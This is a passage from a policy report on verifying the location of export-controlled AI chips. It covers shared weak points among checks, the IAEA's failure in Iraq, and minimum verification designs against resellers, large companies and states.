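| Shared dependency | Checks that rely on it | How they fail together | A check that avoids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip's secret key | Delay-based checks, signed reports about firmware, an auditor's portable challenge | Someone extracts the key | A physical fingerprint |
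| One vendor | The vendor's certificates, software and landmark servers | A breach, a mistake or a reluctance to lose sales | Landmark servers that BIS or its contractor runs |
| The owner's staff and records | Inventories, usage reports, video walkthroughs | Managers tell staff what to record or show | Bank records, electricity bills from the supplier |
| The chip registry | Delay-based checks, site visits and random returns | Someone enters a false address or never registers the chip | Factory output, trade statistics, informants |

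The key may be the most serious of these when the cheat is skilled. If someone extracted it, as Tee and Happel fear, a timed reply, a signed firmware report and a signed record of the chip's work would all be worthless, though they look like three pieces of evidence. Against a cheat who can't extract keys, all three remain useful because each concerns something different.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence also depends heavily on a single company. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia says the signed replies work only on its Blackwell and later Vera Rubin GPUs, so customers with older H100s would lack that part of the check. Nvidia has announced plans to hire a chief compliance officer who reports to its chief executive and board. That could make the company more careful, but it would not give BIS a second source of evidence.

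Visits by different inspectors aren't necessarily independent either. Prosecutors say the Super Micro conspirators used some of the same replica servers for both company auditors and a government inspection. A better second check would have used a different kind of evidence, such as the power the servers drew.

Hidden trackers come closer to real independence because they do not depend on the chip's key, its vendor or its owner. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) describes their use in shipments of products from Dell, Super Micro, Nvidia and AMD. Because smugglers search for them, trackers suit a few suspicious shipments better than routine monitoring.

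A practical way to test whether two checks are independent is to ask a red team to try to defeat both with one action. If the team succeeds, for example by bribing one manager or changing one database entry, the checks should count as one.

### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

The registry is the hardest dependency to remove, because almost every routine check starts from a list of chips that somebody has declared. Nuclear inspectors had the same problem in Iraq. Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, concentrated on the facilities that governments declared, and it failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme.

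Avellar and Grunewald attribute the failure partly to the IAEA's heavy reliance on mechanical, facility-by-facility inspections. Better cameras or more frequent visits could have made the inspectors more confident about the declared sites while showing little about the rest of the country. In terms of the earlier calculation, *p* was the share of diverted material on Iraq's list, and sampling from that list could not reveal what Iraq had left off it.

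The IAEA later adopted what it calls the state-level approach, in which inspectors tailor their checks to a wide range of information about a country's nuclear capabilities. If a country has the equipment and expertise for an activity it has not declared, inspectors have a reason to look further, even when every declared site is in order.

The closest equivalent for chips would be to start counting at the factory. Scher and Thiergart point out that fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced AI chips, so the chips are much easier to count there than in thousands of data centres. Suppose those factories shipped a million chips, and the registry accounts for 960,000 in use and 10,000 scrapped. Then 30,000 are missing, even if every registered chip passes its location check.

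Scher and Thiergart consider counting chips from the factory more reliable than searching for secret data centres. They think such a search may work only if the sites that matter hold more than about 50,000 chips. But companies have already bought millions of chips that no central body has tracked, so the first comparison of factory counts with known chips would start with a large and uncertain number missing.

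### A minimum design for three kinds of adversary

The number of checks needed depends on what the cheat can do. A reseller who wants a quick profit, a large company with its own data centres, and a government differ so much that a single standard would be excessive for the reseller and useless against the government. The table is an untested judgement based on the evidence above.

| Adversary | Minimum checks | Who runs them | What triggers escalation |
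|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller | A record of every sale; delay-based checks; random returns | BIS keeps the record and requests returns; a certified third party times the replies | A missed date for the first reply, continued silence, or a late return |
| Large company | All of these, plus unannounced visits and audits of computing time | Auditors whom BIS accredits and assigns | A chip that fails a challenge on site, totals that do not add up, or an unexplained change of owner |
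| State | Counts from the factory onwards; inspectors and cameras at declared sites; intelligence and protected whistleblowers | Inspectors from the other parties to an agreement or an international body; each country's own agencies | Refused access, a gap in the count, or credible evidence of an undeclared site |

### Against a reseller, two checks and a deadline

A reseller is unlikely to have key-extraction equipment or a private fibre line to Southeast Asia, so a plain delay-based check should work against it, as long as each chip has a deadline for its first reply.

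That deadline is useful only if BIS knows who has the chip. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, recommends that BIS use its existing powers to require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled AI chip. The manufacturer should register each chip before giving up control of it, because a smuggler could otherwise avoid every later check by never registering it.

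Random returns would be the second check. They depend on the registry too, but not on the timing servers or the chip's ability to go online, so they could find chips that a reseller had supposedly put in a warehouse. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

If a chip is still silent after the time allowed for repairs, BIS should ask the reseller to return it within 48 hours, and send an inspector only if the reseller doesn't. This would resolve most false alarms without an inspection.

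### Against a large company, evidence it does not control

A large company may control all the chips and records in a building. It might also rent the chips to a forbidden customer without moving them, and delay-based checks and random returns would not detect this.

Two further checks seem necessary. Auditors should look for missing chips by arriving without notice, choosing servers themselves and challenging the chips with their own equipment. Someone should also look for hidden customers by separately auditing the computing time that the company sold. Neither check can replace the other, because they detect different offences.

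Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit private auditors, but no such scheme exists yet. If BIS creates one, it should also assign the auditors, because a company that could choose and dismiss its own would have some influence over their reports. The timing servers should belong to an organisation separate from the auditors, so that a company would have to corrupt both to hide that a building full of chips was missing.

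Some warnings should lead to a visit even when every chip passes its technical tests. These include a new owner with Chinese ties, a purchase far larger than the buyer's business could use, or more chips imported than auditors have counted. Requiring two technical tests to agree before acting on such a warning would be a mistake, because both may be measuring something the company is happy to reveal.

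### Against a state, a way to find what nobody declared

Scher and Thiergart consider a government willing to spend billions of dollars to evade an agreement. It could take chips apart to extract their keys, order companies to lie, and build a data centre on a military base. They think existing chips are probably not secure enough against such an opponent, and that adequately secure replacements are at least two years away. Until then, all checks based on a chip's own key should together count as one weak check.

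Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, looked for ways to build several strong checks against states. They considered agreements on how countries may use thousands of AI chips over several months, a broader task than locating the chips. They identified six "largely independent" layers:

1. security features inside the chips;
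2. devices that intercept data travelling between chips;
3. sensors that measure such things as power use;
4. whistleblower programmes;
5. interviews with staff;
6. national intelligence.

Baker and colleagues argue that any one of these six layers could verify compliance if countries fully developed it, and that several together would cover one another's weak points. But some of the layers share the same weak points. The devices in the second and third layers have to be attached to chips that inspectors already know about, so they cannot monitor a hidden site. Whistleblowing and interviews could both fail if the government uses a small, loyal team and threatens anyone who talks. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that both methods depend on the people involved in the deception, and they treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task.

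The layers that rely on people are also the only ones that countries could use soon. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the chip features and monitoring devices until researchers make substantial progress. David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, is similarly doubtful about the technical tools in his survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*. He thinks a treaty to pause AI training today would probably require countries to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites.

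A system for catching a state that cheats would therefore need at least one strong check on declared chips, such as resident inspectors with cameras, and at least two separate ways of detecting undeclared ones, such as factory counts and intelligence. One method of detection would not be enough, because a factory count can show that chips are missing but not where they are, and an informant may name a site but be unable to prove what is inside.

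Refusing inspectors access should itself trigger a response, since a government could otherwise block every inspection without consequence. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume that a refusal indicates a violation, and that an AI agreement could make the refusal itself a violation. They also suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would stop one rival from using a false alarm as a pretext but would slow the response to a real one.

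BIS has no such agreement with China and cannot send inspectors there at will. American export controls can limit how many chips reach a Chinese state programme and help estimate that number, but they can't verify where each chip is. BIS can apply the first two designs in countries that want to keep buying American chips, because it can require them to admit inspectors before it allows the next shipment.
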